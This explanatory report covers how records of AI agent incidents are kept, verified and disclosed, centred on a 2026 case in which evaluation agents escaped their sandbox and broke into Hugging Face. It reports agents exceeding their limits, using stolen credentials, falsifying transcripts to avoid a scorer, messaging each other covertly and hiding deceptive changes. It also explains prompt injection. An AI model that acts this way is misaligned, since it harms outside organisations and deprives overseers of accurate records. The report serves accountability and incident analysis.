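# Disclosing oversight records about AI agent incidents and platform faults

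## What are AI oversight records, and who might ask for them?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it do things such as run code, open web pages and send messages. Organisations that build, test or deploy agents keep records of what the agents do and how the software they run on behaves. An oversight record is any record made while watching, testing or investigating an agent, from the raw log of a single run to the report the organisation eventually publishes. When an agent causes damage or nearly does, many people want to see these records, and they want different parts of them.

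This report's running example is an incident from July 2026. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had turned some safeguards off so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. The agents escaped their isolated environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. Its staff found the connection and told Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI made the matter public on 21 July. Much of what outsiders know about the case comes from a technical report published in August by OpenAI, the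 organisation whose conduct most needed explaining.

### Two kinds of content

Some oversight records describe an agent's own hazardous actions. One example is the log of the run in which a model from Anthropic, another large developer, sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July.

Other records contain platform findings, which are recorded conclusions that a platform was defective, was misconfigured or behaved differently from what its users were told. A platform is the model service, tool, software or test environment that an agent runs on and that another party, the vendor, supplies. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, describes an example that also involves Anthropic. After a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner, test machines had a live internet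 connection while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. That finding would be true, and the partner would need to hear it, even if no agent had used the connection.

One event often produces both a record of what agents did and evidence of a platform fault. In late June 2026, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of Artifactory, a program that OpenAI used to store software packages inside its research environment. Late on 4 July, their activity knocked it offline. OpenAI's investigation produced an account of what the agents had done and also found a previously unknown vulnerability in Artifactory, which OpenAI reported to the program's maker, JFrog, on 6 July. The two kinds of content are hard to separate in such a case because the best proof of the flaw is the log of an agent using it.

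### The layers of record

Raw logs and transcripts are the lowest layer. A transcript is the log of one agent run, with its inputs, its actions, the results its tools returned and often its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before or between its actions. These records show the order of events and give some indication of why they happened. For example, OpenAI reviewed chains of thought and actions from millions of runs and found that cheating on tasks had grown more common while the model was in training. Investigators can't count on recreating these records later. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a May 2026 workshop held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, discussed how an AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents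 hard to reproduce. Raw logs also expose more than any other layer. In July the agents passed working Hugging Face credentials to one another and copied private data, so a full set of transcripts would contain other people's secrets as well as OpenAI's.

An outsider can use the dates of monitoring alerts to work out when a company first had a chance to notice a problem. OpenAI's systems, for example, raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. A complete list of alerts also reveals what the monitoring covers and, through its gaps, what it misses.

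Triage notes record how staff interpreted an alert. After the 27 June alert, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. The intrusion into Hugging Face began two weeks later. After the alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the damaged service offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders in charge of incident response had not yet grasped that agents were using the software to leave messages for each other. Triage notes are usually short, and they can be the most awkward pages in the file because they show what specific people knew and decided on a given day.

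A root-cause analysis explains why an incident happened. OpenAI attributes its incident to a combination of tasks that may have had no solution, a model that kept trying for very long stretches, and messages from other agents that drew runs away from their assigned goal. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Such an analysis necessarily distributes fault, here among the operator (the organisation that runs the agents and keeps the records), the software vendor and the test's developers. It can also reveal a good deal about how the operator trains its models.

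The after-action report sets out the changes to be made in response to an incident's causes and records the decision to resume operation. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued voluntary guidance on agent incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. According to a summary by lawyers in National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include documenting the recovery decision and the risk that remains. This is useful discipline, but if the same failure recurs, there will be a record that somebody accepted the chance of it.

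The last layer is the public summary, which is the one the operator controls most. It gives everyone else a common account to cite and dispute. OpenAI's technical report is a long and detailed example. It names Hugging Face, JFrog and the cloud company Modal, on whose platform agents took over a customer's application, but it refers to a storage service where agents used someone's account only as "Organization 1". Readers know about the triage decision of 27 June because OpenAI included it in the report, and they cannot tell from the report alone which other decisions OpenAI left out.

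### Who asks, and for what

The vendor wants enough technical detail to reproduce and repair the fault. JFrog worked with OpenAI to do both and to check the patches. JFrog had no obvious need for the agents' reasoning or Hugging Face's data.

An affected outsider is a person or organisation, other than the operator and the vendor, whose systems, data or interests an agent touched. It wants to know what the agent reached, when, with whose credentials, and whether the way in is still open. Above all, it needs information to compare with its own logs. On 20 July, for example, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on Organization 1's service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face recognised two of them as credentials it had already replaced, and reported that it had found an OpenAI hostname and the same storage account in its own investigation,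 so each side had part of the evidence needed for the identification.

Customers ask more narrowly whether their data is safe and whether the service works. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It did not know then that its own agents were the intruders. In its later report, OpenAI told its own customers that the incident had not affected their data.

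Governments want prompt notice in a form that lets them compare incidents across companies. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, an October 2026 task force, said developers must disclose incidents immediately. (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) Other developers want to know the pattern of failure and the control that would have caught it. NIST's slides for the May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing, a continuous exchange for learning among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, from incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated authority. The same event can call for both, with different records in each.

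Independent investigators need the bottom layers because their job is to check the operator's conclusions. Two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examined the models' behaviour in the July incident. The public mostly wants to know what happened and whether it could happen again, and a good summary can tell them if they have grounds to trust it. A court and the parties before it will want to establish what the company knew and when, and a short triage note may be more useful for that than a long report.

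### Incident, hazard, control incident, near miss

Whether these people can expect to hear about an event depends partly on how the event is classified. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" certain kinds of harm: injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It defines an AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. An agent incident is an AI incident in which an AI agent's actions directly or indirectly cause the harm.

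The American guidance, from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An event can qualify even if it harms no one outside the operator. A control near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. OpenAI's report describes a plausible example of a control near miss from 8 May, when an agent with no internet access tried to get around the block and failed. The broader term "near miss" covers any event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable risk of one.

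The two tests can classify the same event differently. In May and August 2026, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy would not load, so the model went to the live State Department site and submitted the real form, filing 20 incomplete visa applications. According to Hoefer, the department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. This looks like a control incident, but under the OECD's wording it is probably a hazard at most.

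If an attacker plants an instruction in a web page (a prompt injection), and an agent obeys it and leaks a client's files, the OECD would call that an incident. The American agencies treat the agent's action as instructed, so they don't consider it the primary cause of a control incident. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar considers this exclusion a blind spot, which is reasonable from the client's position because the files are leaked either way. The exclusion makes more sense for engineers studying how often agents leave their mandate unprompted, but it would be a poor rule for deciding whom to tell about an incident.

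The visa case also shows why a boundary-crossing agent differs from a hacked system. A hack targets a system or its information, but a control incident starts with the AI system itself, whose security may be working exactly as its owner intended. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the notice for the agency's report on the May workshop, lists attacks on AI systems separately from harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* adds that NIST is considering a separate part of its incident-response guidance for each.

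A hacked company and an operator whose own agent crosses a boundary hold very different records. The hacked company is investigating a stranger, mostly from the traces the stranger left. The operator has the agent's complete log, sometimes including its reasoning, and much of what the operator writes down concerns its own choices about training, monitoring and containment. In July 2026, Hugging Face was the hacked company and OpenAI was the operator, over the same three days.

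### Three aims that conflict

Accountability requires that someone outside the operator can establish what happened and who is responsible for it, which is a reason to release the lower layers early and in full. Confidentiality protects credentials, private data, unpatched flaws and the operator's own research, so it favors releasing summaries, and releasing them late. Evidentiary use means using the record as proof in a lawsuit, a prosecution or a regulator's case. It requires the operator to keep everything unaltered, including material that the operator would rather delete and that could help its opponents.

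The federal practices call for preserving model weights, reasoning traces and even the tool calls that a system refused. Lawyers writing in National Law Review advise companies to reconcile this with their retention schedules and privacy obligations before an incident happens. They note that the guidance doesn't address privilege, the legal right to withhold communications made to get legal advice from a lawyer, and recommend having counsel direct investigations where appropriate. That may protect a company in court, but it may also keep the most candid analysis from the vendor, outsiders and the next developer with the same problem.

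According to Hoefer, the more a report helps prevent the next incident, the more it helps a plaintiff or prosecutor. OpenAI, for example, states in its report that the monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Another developer could read that as a reason to install similar monitoring, but a lawyer for an injured party would ask why OpenAI had not installed it by July.

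## What must a record contain, and can it be trusted as evidence?

A record helps explain an agent incident only if someone can use it to choose between competing explanations. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that most public information about incidents isn't good enough for this. Public databases rely on news stories and voluntary submissions, which rarely include an agent's logs or chain of thought. For example, one database entry attributes a chatbot's offensive remarks to "distributional bias". With fuller records, an investigator might learn whether the instructions given to the people who rated the chatbot's answers caused the remarks.

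Ezell and colleagues propose a framework based on the study of human error in aviation and similar fields, where investigators trace the final mistake back to the conditions and management decisions that contributed to it.

### Three kinds of cause

System factors are choices that the developer made before the agent received its task. They include the training data and human feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions for every use) and the scaffolding (the code that passes text and commands between the model, the user and the tools). In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A transcript of one of these conversations would show the remarks, but an investigator would need the record of the changed prompt to find the cause.

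Contextual factors come from the particular task and its surroundings. The user's request may be vague, a tool may give the agent far more access than the task needs, or a web page may contain false or malicious text.

Cognitive errors are observable mistakes in noticing inputs, interpreting them, choosing what to do or doing it. Ezell and colleagues imagine a coding agent adding payments to a website. It might overlook existing code and plan a duplicate, misunderstand subscriptions and bill customers only once, build its own card form when a safer ready-made one exists, or leave out error handling. They use "cognitive" to describe behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a humanlike mind.

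Investigators need different records to test whether contextual factors, system factors or cognitive errors caused an incident. User prompts, retrieved web pages and tool details bear on contextual factors. Scaffolding logs, system documentation and change logs bear on system factors. The model's reasoning, its outputs and actions, and metadata such as timestamps help with all three, and they are almost the only evidence of cognitive errors. An operator that discards its transcripts therefore loses most of the evidence of what the agent got wrong, though it may still be able to show how it built the agent.

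### What to report and what to keep

Ezell and colleagues divide these records into a set that belongs in every incident report and a larger, more sensitive set that developers and deployers should keep for investigators who ask.

| | In every incident report | Retained and supplied on request |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the non-sensitive parts relevant to the incident | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with timestamps, locations, and anonymised user and session identifiers |
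| System | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, and non-sensitive settings such as the random seed | Documents on training, evaluation and risk mitigation, and a change log for each version. In severe cases, secure access to the model and scaffolding code |
| Tools | Name, version and instructions, what the tool lets an agent do and reach, what access it requires, and what it collects about users | What the agent tried to do with the tool and what came back, how it got access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

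This is much more specific than the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which called for a chain of events and a root-cause analysis but did not specify what evidence the analysis should use.

A weakness of the division is that whoever redacts the log decides which parts are relevant, and that will often be the organisation whose conduct is in question. The second set can be used to check the first, but only if somebody has the power to ask for it.

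Some facts never reach the operator's log. For example, screenshots logged from an agent that controls a web browser may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Users may also be the only people who know which accounts and permissions they gave the agent, so Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask them for diagnostic information, as many software companies already do.

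### A weak filter or a hostile page?

Ezell and colleagues use a prompt injection example to show how causes from different categories can combine. An agent reads a web page while working for a user and then sends the user's private information to a stranger. The system factor might be a weak input filter in the scaffolding, and the contextual factor might be malicious text on the page.

The first record to check is the page exactly as the agent received it. If the text contains an instruction to send the data, the page was hostile. Visiting the page later is a poor substitute because its owner may have changed it.

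Next, the filter's log shows whether the filter received the malicious text. If the filter received the text and let it through, the filter was weak. If the text never went through the filter, a better filter would not have helped, and the developer has a different fault to repair. The change log may show that someone altered the filter shortly before the incident. Finally, the transcript shows what the model did with the text. The model may have treated the instruction as the user's own request, or identified it as suspicious and obeyed anyway.

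In many cases the page was hostile and the filter was weak. The distinction still matters because the developer can improve the filter, while whoever runs the agent can block sites known to carry malicious text. If a report gives only the agent's final action, neither of them can tell which repair would have worked.

Public information was not enough to fully explain EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. Researchers found in 2025 that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the scaffolding had caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, but not why the model complied. To learn why and to judge whether the repair was adequate, they would need the email as Copilot received it,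 the intermediate prompts, the model's outputs and reasoning, and the documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the repair.

### When the log is wrong

All of this assumes that the logs are accurate, and the July 2026 incident gives a reason to check. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher, covered about 1,300 transcripts. Agents had falsified parts of about 90 of them, or roughly 7%. The agents mistakenly assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating.

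Every successful falsification the investigators found was an obvious, small-scale test. They looked for subtler cases, and for cases in which an agent had falsified many entries to achieve some further goal, and found none. They acknowledge that highly successful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript, but say they would then have expected to see some cases of intermediate severity too. That argument is sensible, though it wouldn't cover an agent that went straight from a small test to thorough tampering.

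The 7% figure is the share of transcripts with at least one false entry, not the share of entries that were false. The transcripts came from agents that had used an unsanctioned message board or showed signs of involvement in the intrusion, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary agents falsify their logs.

Gaps were much more common than falsehoods. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because test environments had reset, and some broke off early. To estimate how much was missing, METR randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. It concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The agents had also communicated in places METR's main dataset didn't cover. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed them and checked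 its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

Anyone who receives a log should ask what could write to it. If the agent could alter its own log, the recipient needs to compare the important entries with records the agent could not reach, such as server logs kept by the vendor or by an affected outsider. The recipient should also ask the operator to estimate what is missing and explain how it made the estimate, because an action's absence from an incomplete log is weak evidence that the action never happened.

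Even an accurate log can be summarized wrongly. METR's staff had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. METR's staff caught these errors but expect they missed others. It makes sense to ask for the log entries behind any claim that matters.

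### Proving that nobody changed the log

A recipient may also worry that the operator has edited the log. Tamper-evident logging, which is much older than AI agents, addresses this. *NovaFabric* (2026), one of several recent designs for agent records, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same hash, any change to the data gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the data. An operator can use hashes to protect a log in four steps:

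1. The operator adds a random value, called a salt, to each log entry and hashes the two together.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root.
3. It gives the root to an outsider, who learns nothing from it about the contents of the log.
4. To disclose an entry later, it hands over the entry, its salt, its position and the few other hashes needed to recompute the root. The recipient recomputes the root and compares it with the one the outsider holds.

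The salt stops an attacker from finding a hidden value by hashing guesses. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *selective disclosure mechanics* gives the example of an age between 18 and 100. If the age were hashed without a salt, an attacker could hash all 83 possibilities and see which one matched. A log field recording whether a human had approved an action would have only two possibilities. The IETF's *RFC 9901*, an internet standard from November 2025, uses salted hashes so that someone can reveal parts of a signed document and the recipient can still check that those parts are authentic.

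*RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes how such trees work in public logs of the certificates that identify websites. In its example of a log with seven entries, the proof for the fourth entry consists of three hashes. The recipient hashes the fourth entry and combines the result with the hash of the third to get a hash covering both. The recipient then combines that with the hash covering entries one and two, and combines the result with the hash covering the last three entries. The final result should be the root.

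In a log of 1,024 entries, the first round of pairing leaves 512 hashes, the next leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. The recipient needs one hash for each round, so the entry, its salt, its position and ten hashes are enough to prove that the entry was in the log. With the common SHA-256 function, each hash is 32 bytes, so the ten take up 320 bytes. The other 1,023 entries stay private. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites a calculation by Crosby and Wallach that a log of 80 million events needs a proof of only 3 kilobytes.

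An outsider must hold a copy of the root, because an operator that holds the only copy can change an entry, rebuild the tree and present the new root as the original. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise says that tamper evidence alone doesn't remove the need to trust an operator that runs its own log. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator can show different people different versions of the log.

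In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested this second kind of fraud. They ran ten tests, each with two versions of a 10,000-entry log that split at a different point. Each version was internally consistent, so a checker with no outside reference detected none of the splits. With the roots recorded on a public blockchain, the checker detected all ten. They estimate that recording a new root for every 100 events would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain. The events were synthetic, but the detection results follow from the design and should hold for real events.

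They recommend a blockchain mainly for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral party. They accept that an auditor or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if the operator and its counterparties already trust the same one. How often the operator lodges a root matters more, because an intruder can still rewrite entries that no lodged root covers. If an agent produces one entry a second and the operator lodges a root every 1,024 entries, an entry can remain exposed for up to about 17 minutes.

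### What the proof leaves open

A matching root proves that an entry was in the log when the operator lodged the root and that nobody has changed the entry since, but not that the entry was true. If OpenAI had used this system in July, it would have hashed the agents' falsified entries along with the genuine ones, and all would have passed the check.

It also can't prove that the log is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they don't guarantee completeness, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry to protect. Entries are also unreliable if they were written after an intruder took full control of the machine that makes them. If the operator loses the contents of the log, the root shows only that a log once existed.

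Selective disclosure can also mislead. If an operator releases ten entries showing an agent deleting a company's database but leaves out the one in which an employee approved the deletion, the recipient will blame the agent for something a person authorised, even though all ten entries are genuine and their proofs work. Position numbers help a little, because a recipient who knows that an entry is number 412 of 1,024 can ask for numbers 411 and 413, or ask why the operator won't supply them. But the proofs don't show whether the withheld entries are harmless.

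### Is a chain of thought evidence of why an agent acted?

An agent's chain of thought is evidence, but I would not let a finding about motive rest on it alone. No other record comes as close to a statement of the agent's reasons. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which OpenAI's models wrote about cheating in their chains of thought before they cheated. A false assumption may also appear in the chain of thought long before it affects the agent's actions.

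The July investigation shows how much records of agents' reasoning and messages can add. After examining them, METR concluded that the agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, which is the motive given in the short account of the incident. The server logs of the break-in would probably have looked much the same in either case. The difference matters for OpenAI because protecting the answers would not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

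Research from 2023, cited by Ezell and colleagues, found that a written chain of thought doesn't always match the process that produced the action. Training can also make the chain of thought less informative. Baker and colleagues found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. An operator that offers a chain of thought as evidence should therefore say whether it trained the model on the content of its reasoning. A plan to cheat followed by the matching action is good evidence of purpose, but an innocent chain of thought is much weaker evidence of innocence, particularly after training of that kind.

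Interpretation is also difficult. METR found that excerpts from reasoning were hard to understand without a lot of surrounding context. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI agent that first analysed the episode did not make the deception clear. A second analysing agent suggested that even the first account might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change and the agent that submitted it might have thought that the repository's owner had too. METR regards the behaviour as plainly malicious and deceptive, and the stolen credentials and false description support that view whatever the agent wrote in its reasoning.

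Some designers, such as Bindschaedler and colleagues, log the action that a model proposes but leave out its chain of thought, because the reasoning varies between model versions and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and because the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. This is defensible for a record that two companies will use to settle a dispute over authorisation, but it is a bad choice for an operator investigating its own agents. It also conflicts with the US federal practices, which call for preserving reasoning traces.

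### How long to keep records

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. They suggest longer default periods for agents that handle money, use people's accounts or view dangerous material. When they wrote in May 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it.

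Thirty days of log retention can be too short for an incident that takes time to understand. Under a thirty-day limit, logs made between 7 and 13 July 2026 would have expired by 12 August. METR received its most complete set of transcripts from those dates during a visit that began on 15 August. OpenAI still had them, but they were records of its own tests, and a limit on customers' data need not apply to those. An ordinary business that deploys an agent may not have its logs for that long.

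Repairs can destroy evidence before any scheduled deletion does. According to OpenAI, replacing Artifactory on 6 July erased all the messages that agents had left there, before its incident leaders knew the messages existed. METR saw only one transcript from before the replacement. Copying a system before rebuilding it would avoid this kind of loss, even if nobody yet knows what the copy contains.

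Operators also have good reasons to delete records, since logs may contain personal data and other organisations' secrets. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each entry so that an operator can later destroy the keys and keep the hashes. They don't claim that this would satisfy European privacy law, and investigators couldn't explain an incident from the remaining hashes alone. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that lawmakers specify what developers must preserve. Without such rules, each operator makes this trade-off itself until a lawsuit or an investigation requires it to preserve records.

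### Which agent did it?

Attribution links an action to whoever or whatever carried it out, and it has several levels. An affected outsider first needs to know which organisation was running the agent. After Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, the public waited five days to learn whose agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

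The operator then has to identify the model and the individual run. In July, roughly 1,200 agents posted on the message board. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on the same model often had similar tasks, and they used names they had given themselves. METR's investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name, and two agents with the same task had used versions of it. The investigators could have avoided this confusion if OpenAI's logs had attached a run identifier to every message.

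It also matters who asked for the action. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials after taking up a request from the board, and METR could say only that the instruction probably came from a particular other agent. Bindschaedler and colleagues include a field in every entry that identifies the agent that made the request, the matching entry in that agent's log and the limits of the authority it passed on. In one of their tests, a search for delegated actions in a plain log returned 13 entries, of which one was relevant, while a search of the dedicated field returned only the relevant one. They planted the failures and chose the questions themselves, so the test shows that the field works as intended but gives little evidence of how useful it would be in a real investigation.

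Signatures can make attribution harder to dispute. *AUDITA* (2026) builds on an earlier system, PeerReview, in which every computer signs its messages and keeps them in a tamper-evident log. When an auditor detects a fault, the signatures tie it to the computer responsible, and the logs can prove that the others behaved correctly. A vendor could use the same kind of record to defend itself if an operator blamed the platform for something the operator's own agent did.

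A signature proves only which key somebody used. In July, the agents passed working credentials to one another. If they could have done the same with signing keys, the log would have named the wrong agent with a valid signature. *NovaFabric* ties the signing identity to the running program, which helps only if the operator keeps the key where the agent can't copy it.

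## What should the vendor of a faulty platform be told?

If an operator's records show that a platform was at fault, the operator should tell the vendor early, because usually only the vendor can repair the platform for its other customers. If the fault is a security flaw, the operator also has to keep it from anyone else who could exploit it before the repair. Software companies and security researchers have long handled this through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and the two agree when to publish. This practice suits a flaw in a product such as Artifactory, but it fits less well when somebody has connected a test environment to the internet by mistake or when a model's answers get worse without notice.

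### The steps of coordinated disclosure

OpenAI's dealings with JFrog in 2026 show the usual steps:

1. The finder sends the vendor a private report. OpenAI sent its first on 6 July.
2. The vendor confirms the flaw, normally by reproducing it. OpenAI worked with JFrog on this.
3. The vendor writes a fix, and the finder can check that it works. According to JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, the company released a version that fixed several flaws on 27 July, three weeks after the first report.
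4. The two sides agree when to publish, ideally once customers can install the fix. OpenAI first named Artifactory in public on 28 July, as Fortune (2026) reported, a week after it had announced the incident.
5. The vendor or another authorised body gives the flaw a public identifier, usually a CVE number (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that customers, security companies and governments know they are discussing the same flaw. It can reserve the number while the details are still private. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65926* (2026) shows that JFrog reserved that number on 23 July and published the entry on 12 August.

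People who find flaws often set a deadline so that the vendor can't ignore their report. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives vendors 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. OpenAI's June 2025 policy on reporting flaws in other companies' software sets no default deadline. That seems reasonable for a flaw that a model finds while reading code. A short deadline makes more sense if agents have used the flaw and reached the internet, because the operator can't be sure that the method stayed within its own systems. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents stored material for attacking Artifactory on an outside service.

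Publishing a fix is also risky. JFrog patched a different Artifactory flaw on 28 August, and by 1 September the research group watchTowr was reporting that attackers had exploited it, according to SC Media. By mid-September, JFrog was requiring customers who run Artifactory themselves to log in for new patches and detailed release notes. When it fixed several serious flaws on 26 October, it withheld even their CVE numbers, saying it wanted to protect customers who had not yet upgraded. Withholding details slows attackers, though anyone who obtains the new version can compare it with the old one to see what changed. It also gives customers less information for deciding how urgently to upgrade.

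### What the vendor needs

A useful report to the vendor includes the exact version of the platform, the conditions in which the fault appears, a way to reproduce it, and whether anyone has exploited the fault.

The version matters because a vendor may be maintaining several at once. For the flaw that JFrog patched on 28 August, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) lists six release lines of Artifactory, each with its own fixed version. The operator's settings matter too, because without them the vendor's engineers might test the default configuration and find nothing wrong. JFrog warned that the flaws it fixed on 27 July could combine into a critical attack if a customer had turned on anonymous access, which is off by default.

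Evidence that a flaw has been exploited affects how quickly other people act. OpenAI's agents began using one Artifactory flaw on 9 July. JFrog published it on 12 August as CVE-2026-66384, one of 21 flaws listed with a single release. Its severity score was 5.3 out of 10, which is medium, so a busy administrator could reasonably have left it for later. On 27 August, according to SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026), CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. OpenAI was running Artifactory on its own machines, so JFrog would have had little chance of discovering the agents' activity without OpenAI's help.

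The public entry for a flaw may not say how it was found. The entry for CVE-2026-65926 credits an OpenAI employee as the finder and doesn't mention agents, so a reader can't tell whether a person found the flaw by examining the software or an agent found it during a test.

Vendors rarely need full transcripts. Besides exposing other people's secrets, a transcript may include hundreds of steps unrelated to the fault. An engineer can instead write a short reproduction with invented data, and keep the transcript in case the vendor can't make the reproduction work. Customer records should stay out of the report unless the fault depends on something in them, and even then an artificial record will usually do.

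A report to the vendor can mostly leave out the operator's own failings. JFrog did not need to know that OpenAI's on-call staff had let a test run continue on 27 June. But some failings are also conditions of the fault. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same Artifactory credential, and JFrog needed to know what access that credential gave to understand how an agent could gain more. An operator's lawyer might prefer to omit such a detail, but the vendor could then be unable to reproduce the fault.

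### Could the first report have prevented the July intrusion?

Even an instant fix for the flaw OpenAI reported on 6 July would probably not have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI had already blocked the route it knew about and believed it had solved the problem when it resumed cyber evaluations the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). By 8 July, agents had reached the public internet through a separate flaw that neither company knew about.

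The report could still protect JFrog's other customers from the first flaw, though reporting a flaw to its vendor does not contain the agents that found it. It could also have prompted JFrog to search for related weaknesses, but the search would have taken more than a day, and OpenAI would have had to keep its evaluations paused in the meantime.

An earlier report would have given JFrog a better chance of finding other flaws before July. According to OpenAI, agents first used an Artifactory flaw to reach the internet on 26 May, 41 days before the report to JFrog, and an internal team noticed disallowed internet access at around the same time. On 27 June, responders also found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. If OpenAI had contacted JFrog on either occasion, JFrog might have examined the relevant features and found the other flaws. It might equally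 have missed them, since nobody yet knew they existed. The more likely benefit would have been to OpenAI itself, because writing the report would have required someone there to work out what the agents were doing.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) gives an account more flattering to both companies. It says OpenAI disclosed the flaws "immediately" and was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. This fits OpenAI's dates only if we count from 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken control of Artifactory. OpenAI reported a flaw the next day and had a rebuilt system running within hours. But agents had been using Artifactory flaws for weeks by then, and "fully patched" can only mean patched against the flaws the companies knew about. Other customers who ran their own copies had to wait until 27 July for a release.

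OpenAI later reported the other flaws its agents had found, and the patches came out in stages. JFrog lists the fix for CVE-2026-66384 under its release of 12 August, 15 days after OpenAI publicly named Artifactory and a week after OpenAI's researchers described the agents' activity at the Black Hat security conference. In the meantime, attackers knew which product to examine. Naming it was still defensible, because JFrog's customers needed a reason to install the July release, but the companies could have told the public more clearly that further fixes were coming.

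### Test environments shared by several clients

Artifactory's sole maker could fix it and publish a notice. The test environments run by Irregular, a Tel Aviv security-testing company, were harder to deal with because several competing AI developers relied on them and each saw only its own tests. In the summer of 2026, some of these developers disclosed that their models had reached the real internet during Irregular's simulated hacking exercises and broken into real organisations. These cases were separate from the Hugging Face intrusion.

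OpenAI's public announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and reported on 30 July that it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Willison (2026) noted that the incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. According to BTW Media, Anthropic paused the relevant tests, notified Irregular and contacted the organisations its models had entered.

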